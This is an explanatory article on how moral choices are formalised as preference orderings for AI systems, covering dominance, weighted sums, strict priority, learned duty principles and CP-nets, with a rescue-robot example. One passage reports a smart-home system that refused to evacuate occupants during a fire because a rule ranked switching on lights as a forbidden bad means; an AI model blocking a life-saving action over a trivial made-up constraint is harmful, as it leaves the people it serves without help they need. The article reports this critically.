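# How Moral Choices Are Formalised as Preferences for AI

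## What does it mean to state a moral choice as preferences?

In decision theory, economics and much of artificial intelligence, a preference is a comparison between two things that a decision-maker could choose or bring about. A set of these comparisons over the same options forms a preference relation, which a decision procedure can use to pick an option. Moral philosophers use the same structure, with "morally better" in place of "more wanted". Researchers now apply it to AI systems that moderate content, drive cars or help allocate donor organs.

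The idea of starting from comparisons rather than quantities is about a century old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists used to explain a person's preference for X over Y by saying that X gave more pleasure. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should only say which of two options ranks higher. Comparisons suit moral judgement for a similar reason, since people can often say that one act is worse than another but not by how much. Computer scientists adopted the same starting point. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) covers work on systems from online recommenders to Mars rovers, and uses as its basic object a relation between two options, read "at least as good as".

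### Whose ordering is it?

Suppose a rescue robot reaches a man who refuses to leave a flooding house. An ordering of the robot's options could record what somebody wants (the man wants to stay), what is morally better, or what people judge to be morally better. The phrase "moral preference" covers all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "preference" in the strict sense for an agent's subjective evaluation, but adds that objective betterness seems to have the same logical structure. One set of definitions therefore serves every reading, but the notation doesn't show which reading an author means.

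What people judge to be moral can differ from what they want for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants agreed that the most moral self-driving car was a utilitarian one, which would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people, but they did not want to own one. The median stated likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers, and 19 when respondents imagined the car sacrificing them and a family member for the greater good. A system that learned "moral preferences" from purchases would therefore get a different ordering from one that learned them from a moral questionnaire. Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) had already distinguished a person's "ethical" preferences from their "subjective" ones.

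The gap between what people judge better and what is better is harder to measure, and some philosophers would narrow it. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) examines "ideal-advisor" accounts, on which moral facts consist in the preferences of a community of idealised advisors. Adler worries that even these advisors might rank the same options differently, so a rule would be needed for merging their rankings. Survey respondents are not idealised, so even on these accounts an ordering learned from them is at best evidence about what is morally better.

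AI research often doesn't distinguish between these readings. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, developers elicit people's moral judgements with standard tools for eliciting preferences, which assume that those preferences are stable and often that a linear utility function ranks them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, rarely separates values from preferences and that it treats a deep moral commitment and a passing liking as the same kind of feedback.

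Philosophers disagree about whether a robot can prefer anything. Some hold that preferences are states of mind and that machines have none, while functionalists identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour. The formal theory doesn't depend on the answer, because a decision preference is just a comparison between two available options that a procedure uses to choose between them.

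### Options and comparisons

The robot has three options at first, and a fourth may turn up later. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Option | What the robot does | Protection from harm | Respect for consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Carries the man out over his objection | 5 | 1 |
| B | Helps him upstairs with his agreement and leaves a life jacket | 2 | 4 |
| C | Leaves a radio on the doorstep and moves on | 1 | 3 |
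| A+ | Carries him out as in A, but with a helmet on his head | 6 | 1 |

For now, only the order of the numbers within each column matters. A 5 for protection and a 4 for consent are not measured in the same unit, so there is no basis yet for adding them.

The option set consists of the actions, plans or outcomes available in one situation. These options must be mutually exclusive. If the robot could both leave a radio and carry the man out, doing both would be a separate option with its own row.

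The basic comparison is weak preference, written x ≿ y, which means that x is at least as good as y. Two other relations follow from it. Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≿ y but not y ≿ x. Indifference, x ~ y, holds when both x ≿ y and y ≿ x, so the two are equally good. A preference set is an option set together with its ordering.

Dominance is one cautious way to get an ordering from the table. Under this rule, x ≿ y exactly when x scores at least as high as y on both values, and x dominates y if it also scores higher on at least one. B dominates C because it scores 2 to 1 on protection and 4 to 3 on consent. Dominance does not rank A against B, since A protects better and B respects consent better. It does not rank A against C either, because A protects the man far better than C, a radio on the doorstep, but C scores 3 to 1 on consent.

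So there is a fourth case besides better, worse and equally good, in which neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x. It is tempting to write this down as a tie. That would be a mistake, because indifference is a positive finding that two options are equally good, and here there is no finding in either direction. Pigozzi and colleagues give the two cases separate symbols for this reason. Philosophers often call such a pair incommensurable. The word has another sense, "lacking a common unit of measurement", and that sense matters less than it sounds. As the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen remarked in *Reason and Justice* (2016), someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them, common unit or no. (Philosophers dispute whether any pair of options is truly incommensurable, or whether people just fail to see which one is better.)

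Most of the theory depends on whether a relation has certain properties. Completeness requires that for every two options x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x. Transitivity requires that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Acyclicity is weaker and rules out only closed loops of strict preference, such as x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x. Every transitive relation is acyclic, but not every acyclic relation is transitive. If x ~ y, y ~ z and x ≻ z, there is no strict loop, but transitivity would require z ≿ x, which x ≻ z rules out. Dominance is transitive but can be incomplete, as in the robot's case.

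A relation is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself, and antisymmetric if no two different options tie.

| Kind of order | Properties | Unranked pairs? | Ties? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preorder | Reflexive, transitive | Possible | Possible |
| Partial order | Reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric | Possible | No |
| Total preorder, or weak order | Reflexive, transitive, complete | No | Possible |
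| Complete, or linear, order | Reflexive, transitive, complete, antisymmetric | No | No |

The robot's dominance ordering is a partial order, because no two rows of its table have the same scores. Many authors use "partial ordering" more loosely, for any transitive ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

### When one number per option is enough

Engineers like to give each option a single number and have the machine choose the option with the highest. *Theory of Choice*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states when such numbers can preserve the whole preference relation. For a finite set of options, a function U with x ≿ y if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y) exists exactly when the relation ≿ is complete and transitive.

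If numbers represent the relation, so that x ≿ y exactly when x's number is at least as large as y's, then the relation is complete and transitive, because "at least as large as" is complete and transitive on numbers. Conversely, suppose the relation is complete and transitive, and let U(x) be the number of options in the set that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so U(x) ≥ U(y). If x ≿ y fails, then y ≿ x by completeness, so by transitivity y is at least as good as everything that x is at least as good as. Since y is also at least as good as itself, and x is not at least as good as y, U(y) > U(x). Therefore x ≿ y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y).

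If somebody ranked the robot's options A ≻ B ≻ C, the counts would be 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 900, 2 and −7 would represent the ranking equally well, because any strictly increasing transformation preserves the order. These numbers are ordinal, so the gap between 900 and 2 doesn't show how much better A is than B. A procedure that multiplies scores by weights and adds them requires more than ordinal information.

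The same count does not give a valid ranking for dominance, because dominance is incomplete. A is at least as good as only itself, so it gets 1. B is at least as good as itself and C, so it gets 2. C gets 1. Read as a ranking, these numbers put B above A and make A and C equally good, but dominance supports neither claim. Whenever x ≻ y, x still has the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies that x is better. A single score computed from an incomplete ordering therefore contains comparisons that nobody made, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell which ones they are.

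### Maximal and optimal options

A choice function is a rule that takes an option set and returns the options that may be chosen, always at least one. If it returns several, the agent acts on one of them. There are two obvious ways to build a choice function from a preference relation.

One rule returns the optimal options, those weakly preferred to every available option. The other returns the maximal options, those to which no available option is strictly preferred. From {A, B, C}, dominance removes only C. A and B are both maximal, but no option is optimal, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. The first rule therefore returns an empty set, so it is not a choice function, while the second returns {A, B}.

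When preferences are complete, the optimal options and the maximal options are the same. Every optimal option is maximal, even without completeness. For the converse, take a maximal x and any other option y. Completeness gives x ≿ y or y ≿ x. If only y ≿ x held, y would be strictly better and x would not be maximal, so x ≿ y. This holds for every y, so x is optimal. Completeness does not guarantee that an optimal or maximal option exists. In a loop x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, each option is worse than another, so both sets are empty. Over finitely many options, acyclicity guarantees that a maximal one exists.

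Sen thinks that moral philosophy has been seriously harmed by ignoring the distinction between an option that is at least as good as every other and an option that no other beats. In Sen's example, Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. If both outcomes are better than everything else on the list, Ashraf has enough reason to choose either and reject the rest.

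The robot's case differs slightly from Sen's because only B beats C, whereas both of Ashraf's options beat the rejected ones. If the stairs collapse and B becomes impossible, C becomes a maximal option alongside A. An option that dominance has removed may return when the menu changes, so a procedure that permanently deletes C after the first comparison can go wrong.

Sen rejects the claim that if x is not better than y, then y must be at least as good as x. He replies that this only restates the demand for completeness, which logic does not require, and that defending completeness as useful for making decisions would beg the question, since maximal options already allow reasoned choice. This seems right, and it shows that a ranking with gaps is coherent and usable, though not that the gap between Nineveh and the thousand lives is a fact about value rather than a limit on Ashraf's insight.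 Sen allows for both. "Assertive" incompleteness is a settled conclusion that neither option ranks at least as high as the other. "Tentative" incompleteness might go away with more information or thought, as when the robot does not yet know how high the water will rise.

Either kind of incompleteness may remain when an agent has to act. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability": agents may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. The donkey is usually said to have been indifferent between them. Sen prefers to say that it could not rank them and died waiting for an optimal haystack, when either maximal one would have kept it alive. Reasoning alone does not determine which maximal option to take, and people seem to use something else to decide. *Why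 AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites work on two-stage choice, in which a person first narrows the options to the maximal ones and then applies a secondary criterion, often with some randomness.

Choosing among maximal options can violate a standard consistency condition, as the helmet example shows. From {A, B}, the robot may choose either option. If we add A+, which dominates A (6 beats 5, and consent stays at 1) but not B, the robot may no longer choose A but may still choose B. This violates what economists call property β: if a choice function returns both x and y from a smaller set, it must return both or neither from any larger set that contains it. Choice among maximal options satisfies β only if the preferences are complete and transitive. It follows that no single complete and transitive ranking, and so no single score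 per option, reproduces the robot's permitted choices across these two menus. The robot is therefore irrational if β is a test of rationality. On Sen's view, its choices are not odd, because A and B were never tied, and an improvement on A need not be an improvement on B.

### Where an ordering enters a decision procedure

Ranking the options is one part of a machine's moral decision, which Baum and Slavkovik (2025) divide into stages in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant factors and ranks the options, at least partially. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into categories such as permissible, impermissible and obligatory. In moral decision, it selects one of the permissible options and carries it out.

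Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a content-moderation system that must either censor or leave up a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, during the Vietnam War. They mark each option as favourable, unfavourable or neutral on three morally relevant factors. They leave out the hour of posting and the author's name, which do not matter morally.

| | Photo of a naked child | Photo in the public domain | Historical document |
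| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censor | + | neutral | − |
| Leave up | − | + | + |

Neither row dominates the other, so on these marks alone both options are maximal and neither is optimal. To rank them, the designer has to add a rule for combining the marks. One rule is to count the favourable marks, which gives 1 for censoring and 2 for leaving the post up, so leaving it up is preferred. Alternatively, each option could take the mark of its most decisive factor. If that is the historical value for censoring and the child's nakedness for leaving the post up, both options get a minus and tie. The same marks thus yield a strict preference under one rule and indifference under the other, and the photograph gives no basis for choosing between the rules.

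Assessment then needs a rule for which options are permissible. If an option must have two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If any unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither is. In another version of the case, censoring the post scores 3 points, leaving it up scores 4, and any option with a positive score is permissible. Leaving the post up ranks higher, but censoring it is still allowed. This separates "morally better" from "morally required", which a ranking alone cannot do. It also leaves room at the decision stage for considerations such as efficiency, as long as they do not override the moral constraints.

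In the formal model, the final choice uses an ordering of only the options that passed assessment, which can change which option is optimal. Suppose the robot may not do anything that scores below 2 on consent. This rules out A and leaves the permissible set {B, C}, in which B is now optimal because it dominates C. If the rule is instead a minimum of 3 on protection, only A is left. The dominance ordering is the same in both cases, so the different results come entirely from the threshold, and whoever sets it needs to justify it morally. If both minimums apply, no option passes, and Baum and Slavkovik provide a fallback in which the system takes the least objectionable option, asks a human or defers the action.

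## How is an order over actions built from several values or duties?

A designer who has scored each option on several values must then combine the scores into an order. Dominance uses only the order of the scores on each value. A weighted sum sets how much of one value makes up for a loss in another, strict priority ranks the values themselves, and a learned comparison takes its rule from example judgements. On protection and consent, the rescue robot's options score (5, 1) for carrying the man out (A), (6, 1) for carrying him out with a helmet (A+), (2, 4) for helping him upstairs (B) and (1, 3) for leaving a radio (C).

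### Dominance

If vᵢ(x) is the score of option x on value i, then x dominates y when x scores at least as high as y on every value, vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y), and strictly higher on at least one. This order requires no weights or priorities among the values. It is transitive, but it is incomplete because it ranks only A+ above A and B above C among the robot's four options.

Dominance ranks a smaller share of option pairs as the number of values grows. Suppose each value is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, and never ties. With two values, one option dominates the other in half of all pairs. With seven, one does in 1 pair out of 64.

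Ordering actions by dominance can also permit too much. Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, imagine a doctor who can either save one patient or hand out chocolates to eleven. They score saving the patient 10 on human life and handing out the chocolates 11 on pleasure. Neither option dominates the other, so a rule that permits any undominated option allows the doctor to hand out the chocolates.

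### Weighted sums

Scalarisation turns the scores into one number, usually by a weighted sum. With weight w on protection and 1 − w on consent, the robot's formula is

U(x) = w · protection(x) + (1 − w) · consent(x).

A then scores 1 + 4w, A+ scores 1 + 5w, B scores 4 − 2w and C scores 3 − 2w. A and B tie when 1 + 4w = 4 − 2w, which gives w = 0.5, or equal weight on the two values. A+ scores higher than B once w exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), where 1 + 5w = 4 − 2w. When w is between 3/7 and 1/2, the helmet changes the choice, because B beats A but loses to A+.

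| Weight on protection | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Between 0 and 2/7 | B, C, A+, A |
| Between 2/7 and 1/3 | B, A+, C, A |
| Between 1/3 and 3/7 | B, A+, A, C |
| Between 3/7 and 1/2 | A+, B, A, C |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | A+, A, B, C |

The order is complete and transitive at every weight because it ranks actions by numerical score. The tie at w = 0.5 is true indifference, so any improvement to A, however small, breaks the tie.

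A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. If the designer doubles every protection score, A and B tie at w = 1/3 instead of 1/2. Dominance is unaffected, because doubling a column doesn't change the order of its scores.

Some reasonable compromises also never come first, whatever the weight. Let D be a fifth option, in which the robot wears the man down with warnings until he agrees to climb onto the roof, with scores (3, 2). None of the other options dominates D. Its weighted score is 2 + w, which beats A only when w is below 1/3 and beats B only when w is above 2/3, so D never comes first.

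The simplest implementation is JEREMY, a program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen wrote to apply Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure, from −2 to 2, and its likelihood, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies each pleasure by its likelihood, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. The weights come from the theory, which counts everyone equally. The researchers moved on to other methods because most ethicists think that adding up pleasure this way can favour actions that violate somebody's rights, such as killing one person to save five.

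The flooded house case doesn't determine w, but the designer often doesn't need an exact value. When only A, B and C are available, any w above 1/2 selects A and any w below it selects B. The designer has to decide only whether three points of protection are worth more than three points of consent, which is the moral question the case already raises. This partly answers the objection that the weights are arbitrary.

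Another reply is that an agent's behaviour implies weights whether or not anybody wrote them down. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, shows how to recover them for a machine with two actions, such as a car that either brakes or drives on. The car brakes when some danger score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real pedestrians (a higher true positive rate, TPR) but causes more braking for plastic bags (a higher false positive rate, FPR). If the threshold minimises the expected loss, then at that point

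dTPR/dFPR = (loss from a false alarm ÷ loss from a miss) × (share of harmless cases ÷ share of dangerous cases).

Suppose that one case in a hundred is dangerous and the slope on the left is 0.5. The car then treats hitting a pedestrian as 99 ÷ 0.5 = 198 times as bad as braking for nothing. In a simulation, Bontempi built 20 agents with known loss ratios and recovered the ratios from the agents' decisions. Bontempi points out that a driver in Naples who accepts a car trained on empty Arizona roads implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the car's designers did.

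This makes it hard to dismiss weights as artificial. But it doesn't justify any particular weight, and the equation gives a ratio for any threshold, even one chosen by accident.

### Strict priority

Strict, or lexicographic, priority needs no exchange rate between the values, but somebody has to rank them. With protection first, x ≻ y when protection(x) > protection(y), or when the two protection scores are equal and consent(x) > consent(y). The ranking is A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C. With consent first, it becomes B ≻ C ≻ A+ ≻ A, and the radio on the doorstep (C) rises from last place to second, above both rescues. Both orders are complete and transitive.

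Both of these rankings also appear in the table of weights. A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority if the scores have limits. For example, when all scores are whole numbers from 1 to 6, any weight on protection above 5/6 gives the protection-first order. Some engineers build priorities this way. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a robot in which Vanderelst and Winfield implemented Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as penalties, with the largest for breaking the first law and the smallest for breaking the third. Nallur warns that a small change in the code, even a typo, could reverse the robot's priorities.

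Ranking the violations directly avoids the need to tune penalties. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, does this for an unmanned aircraft. Its "ethical policy" lists concerns, such as not colliding with people, and gives a higher rank to those that are worse to violate. In normal flight the aircraft follows plans that its makers have already checked. If no plan is available, or the current one isn't working, it gets new routes from a separate planner, which labels each route with the concerns it might violate. The aircraft compares the routes' violations at the highest rank first, moves down a rank if they tie, and prefers the route with fewer. It does not retry a plan that has already failed for the same goal.

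In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three routes.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with rank |
| --- | --- |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

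Only the field with people has a violation at rank 5, so it comes last, even though the field with power lines has twice as many violations. The other two tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines does worse at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

Dennis and colleagues call this a total order over plans. But plans with the same number of violations at every rank count as equally ethical, so in the terms used here it is a weak order, complete and transitive. People outside the system supply the concerns and their ranks. Completeness depends on assuming that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, such as landing or taxiing. If two contexts overlap, and each has a concern that the other's policy doesn't mention, the agent may have no way to compare those concerns. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for later work.

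An explicit policy lets researchers prove properties of the agent. In a scenario with an erratic intruder aircraft, Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to cover every order in which plans might succeed or fail. They proved that whenever the agent violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took under half a minute. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) add the necessary qualification that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

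The proof also takes the ranks as given. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks damage to the agent's own aircraft 1, airport hardware 2, people 3 and manned aircraft 4, and the agent turns left. The accompanying program listing reverses these ranks, presumably by mistake. With the reversed ranks, the published rule would send the aircraft straight on.

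Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use a very similar comparison for AI systems in general, and want it to guide training as well as action. For each ethical property i, let vᵢ(a) be 1 if action a violates it and 0 if not. The number of violations at priority level L is

V_L(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over all properties i at level L.

To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority level at which their numbers of violations differ and prefers the action with fewer violations at that level. In the first example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates protection of life, at priority 100, and lying violates truthfulness, at priority 50. The actions differ at level 100, so the program prefers the lie, even though nobody wrote an exception for lying to attackers. The priorities only rank the values, so a value at 100 does not count as twice as important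 as one at 50. Some properties, such as non-discrimination, can be hard rules. The program rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if an alternative breaks none.

In the flooded house case, the same program would miss two differences that even dominance can detect, because its properties are yes-or-no. Drechsler and Plump's sample list puts respect for autonomy at 70. Carrying the man out violates autonomy, with or without the helmet. If staying in the house counts as endangering his life, B and C both violate protection of life. A and A+ therefore rank above B and C, but A has the same counts as A+, and B has the same counts as C.

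Formally this order is complete and transitive, as with the aircraft, but when two actions have equal counts, Drechsler and Plump's program reports that the specification is underdetermined, not that the actions are equally good. A person can then decide or add a property. In the robot's case, a finer measure of danger would break the tie. Drechsler and Plump also concede that a total order of priorities may be too rigid, and that a correct comparison gives the wrong answer if the system has misdescribed the situation, for instance by classifying manipulation as ordinary persuasion.

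### When a small gain beats a large loss

Suppose the robot can raise the man's protection from 2 to 2.1 by ignoring everything he asks for, which lowers consent from 4 to 0. If protection ranks first, the robot should ignore him. The answer would be the same if the consent at stake were a thousand times greater.

For some pairs of values, defenders of strict priority want this result. Gervois and colleagues set out to model the view that no amount of pleasure from chocolate can equal saving a life, and few people would object to ignoring the chocolate in that case. Strict priority is harder to defend when the higher value has fine gradations, as protection does here. One remedy is to score protection coarsely, as "likely to survive" or "likely to drown", and use consent to rank actions within each band. The order remains complete and transitive, but a tiny change in protection at the edge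 of a band can now outweigh everything else.

The aircraft policy is already coarse, since its concerns are events such as collisions and it ignores the degree of a violation. But the problem still arises when outcomes are uncertain. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* considers an action that has only some chance of killing an innocent person but would save many others. If a lexical priority theory rules out every action with any such chance, almost nothing is permissible. If small chances are acceptable, somebody has to decide how small, and the theory involves trade-offs after all. In the aircraft, the planner labels routes with the concerns they *risk* violating, so a remote chance of hitting someone and a near-certain collision can get the same label.

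Strict constraints can go wrong even when the designers have assigned sensible values. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report on a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. They had given people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The system followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The occupants needed light to get out, so the system treated turning on the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. The system applies a prohibition rather than a ranking of values, but it fails in the same way, because a trivial harm overrides people's lives. Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved the specification without noticing the problem.

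Strict priority therefore seems safest when any difference on the higher value is large. This is true when a life is weighed against a chocolate, but not when two actions score 2.1 and 2 on the higher value.

### Mixing weights and priorities

A designer can rank groups of values by priority and weight the values within each group. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) does this with the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS). The user sorts the values into layers called strata and marks each action +1, 0 or −1 on each value, depending on whether it promotes, does not affect or demotes that value. In the additive version, MARS adds up each action's marks within each stratum and compares the totals from the top stratum down.

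Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who will die without insulin and could take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property. Not taking it scores the opposite on all three. If Hal's life is alone in the top stratum, he takes the insulin. If both lives are in the top stratum, each action totals 0 there, so the property score breaks the tie and Hal does not take the insulin. MARS also allows weights within a stratum. Doubling the weight on Hal's life changes the top totals to +1 for taking the insulin and −1 for not taking it, so he takes it.

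The additive rule gives a complete and transitive order over actions because it compares lists of totals lexicographically. Badea emphasises that MARS, unlike the aircraft policy, doesn't need a total order over the values. The additive version avoids needing one by summing values in the same stratum, which treats them as exchangeable. A simpler version compares two actions by the most important value on which they differ. This version does need a total order, because if two values in the same stratum favoured different actions, its formula would make each action better than the other.

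The user of MARS supplies the strata, the marks and any weights, and chooses the version. Badea reports that with suitable settings MARS reproduces the results of several earlier systems. This shows that MARS is flexible, but a tool that can be set to match any verdict gives no evidence about which verdict is right.

Gervois and colleagues allow the priorities themselves to have gaps. They call the values "modalities" of the good, and the designer supplies a strict partial order saying which modalities prevail over which. Action x is then better than action y when

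- x scores higher than y on at least one modality, and
- for every modality on which y scores higher, x also scores higher on some modality that prevails over it.

With no priorities, this rule is the same as dominance. If every pair of modalities has a priority, it becomes the lexicographic rule. For an intermediate case, suppose the robot must smash a cupboard to get the helmet, and the designer gives protection priority over property but does not rank protection against consent. A+ no longer dominates A, because it is worse for the man's property, but it is still better under this rule. A and B remain unranked relative to each other.

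The order over actions is therefore incomplete by design, but it is always transitive, and no two actions can each be better than the other. If x and y were each better than the other, we could choose a modality m that favours x and that no other modality favouring x prevails over. Since y is better than x, some modality n favouring y would prevail over m. Since x is better than y, some modality favouring x would prevail over n and so, by transitivity, over m. This contradicts the choice of m.

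The argument works only if the priorities are transitive. Gervois and colleagues give an example in which the priorities among four modalities form a loop, and each of two actions is better than the other. They also mention possible links with conditional preference networks, in which the preference on one feature can depend on the value of another.

### Learned comparisons of duties

All the methods described so far need someone to state weights or priorities in advance. Anderson and colleagues instead had a program learn them from verdicts on particular cases. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which are obligations that a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case.

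The program MedEthEx advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores each action from −2 to 2 on nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy, in that order. In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −2, 2). Ethicists judged that the health worker should accept the refusal because the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

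Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights as not expressive enough, and their training cases support this. Let n, b and a be the weights on the three duties. In the antibiotic case, accepting is the right answer and differs from trying again by (−4, −4, +3), so a weighted sum gives that answer only if 3a > 4(n + b). In another case, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Trying again is the right answer here and differs from accepting by (+2, +2, −2), which requires n + b > a. The two conditions imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible unless a, the weight on respect for autonomy, is negative.

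However, this is partly due to the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 10 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 1 would fit all four training cases.

MedEthEx learns lower bounds on the differences between two actions' scores. From four training cases and their reversals, it learned four clauses, each a set of these bounds. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause.

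| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

In the dilemma MedEthEx handles, this means the health worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a large benefit. The four cases were enough to settle all 18 that can arise.

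The same group's later tool, GenEth, builds such principles in a dialogue with ethicists. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) explain how it learns. Every bound starts at its lowest possible value, and GenEth raises selected bounds until no clause accepts a comparison that the ethicists rejected. The paper applies a principle with seven duties and ten clauses to a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot reduces its sensor readings to true-or-false facts. A decision tree, built from an ethicist's examples, turns these facts into duty scores for each action, and the robot then sorts the actions using the principle.

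In their example, the robot has reminded a patient to take medication and the patient has refused. Warning the patient that the robot will notify an overseer and notifying the overseer score the same on preventing harm, but notifying violates autonomy more seriously (−2 against −1). The robot therefore ranks warning first and notifying second, ahead of waiting for another task.

A learned principle can leave pairs of actions unranked. Sometimes one clause favours the first action and another clause favours the second, in which case Liao and colleagues say that neither is preferable. Sometimes no clause applies in either direction. Suppose the rescue robot has learned that x is preferable to y if

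- x is at least 3 points better on consent, or
- x is at least 1 point better on protection and at most 2 points worse on consent.

For the four original options, this gives the complete order B ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ C. But if two options had the same protection score and differed by one point on consent, neither clause would apply, even though one would dominate the other.

Transitivity can fail too. If we add the compromise D, with scores (3, 2), then D beats B because it gains 1 point of protection and loses 2 of consent. A beats D because it gains 2 points of protection and loses 1 of consent. But B beats A because it is 3 points better on consent, so the ranking is circular. The clauses that MedEthEx learned have the same defect. Actions with scores (2, 0, −1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, −2, 2) form a loop in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. This doesn't arise in MedEthEx because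 it only compares two actions. Anderson and colleagues left open whether relations between duties are transitive.

The people who judge the training cases determine the principle. In MedEthEx they were ethicists, but Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose asking the public as well. They let the agent take any action unless another is strictly preferable to it, so it can act despite gaps in the ranking. But in the loop of A, B and D, every action has another that is strictly preferable to it, so their rule returns no action. Testing the principle on more two-action cases might not reveal this problem, because the judges may agree with each of the three comparisons.

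## How are moral preferences represented when they depend on context?

Suppose a home-care robot finds its patient feverish and confused at night. It can treat him now or wait for a doctor, and it can report his condition to his daughter or keep it private. In an emergency, it is better to treat him now and report his condition. Otherwise, it is better to wait and keep his condition private. No single ranking of these options therefore holds in both contexts.

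The designer could rank every outcome separately when there are few features. With "emergency or not" as a third feature, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes to rank. In general, n two-valued features give 2ⁿ outcomes, so 20 features give 1,048,576.

### Preferences with all else equal

People usually state preferences about one feature at a time. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes a philosopher who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant tables of similar height, wood and price. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") preference.

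A conditional preference network, or CP-net, builds an ordering from such preferences using a graph and a set of tables. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second can depend on the value of the first, which is called its parent. Each feature's table lists which value is better for every combination of its parents' values. In the robot's net, arrows run from emergency to both treatment and reporting.

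| Feature | Context | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | Any | No emergency ≻ emergency |
| Treatment | Emergency | Treat ≻ wait |
| Treatment | No emergency | Wait ≻ treat |
| Reporting | Emergency | Report ≻ silent |
| Reporting | No emergency | Silent ≻ report |

A net with 20 two-valued features and at most two parents for each needs no more than 80 such rows.

An improving flip changes one feature to the value that its table prefers, given the current values of its parents. One outcome is strictly preferred to another when a chain of improving flips leads up to it. Starting from "emergency, wait, silent", the robot's net allows a flip from waiting to treating and then a flip from silence to reporting. "Emergency, treat, report" is therefore better than "emergency, wait, silent". All the chains together give this order:

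| Level, best first | Outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | No emergency, wait, silent |
| 2 | No emergency, wait, report; no emergency, treat, silent |
| 3 | No emergency, treat, report |
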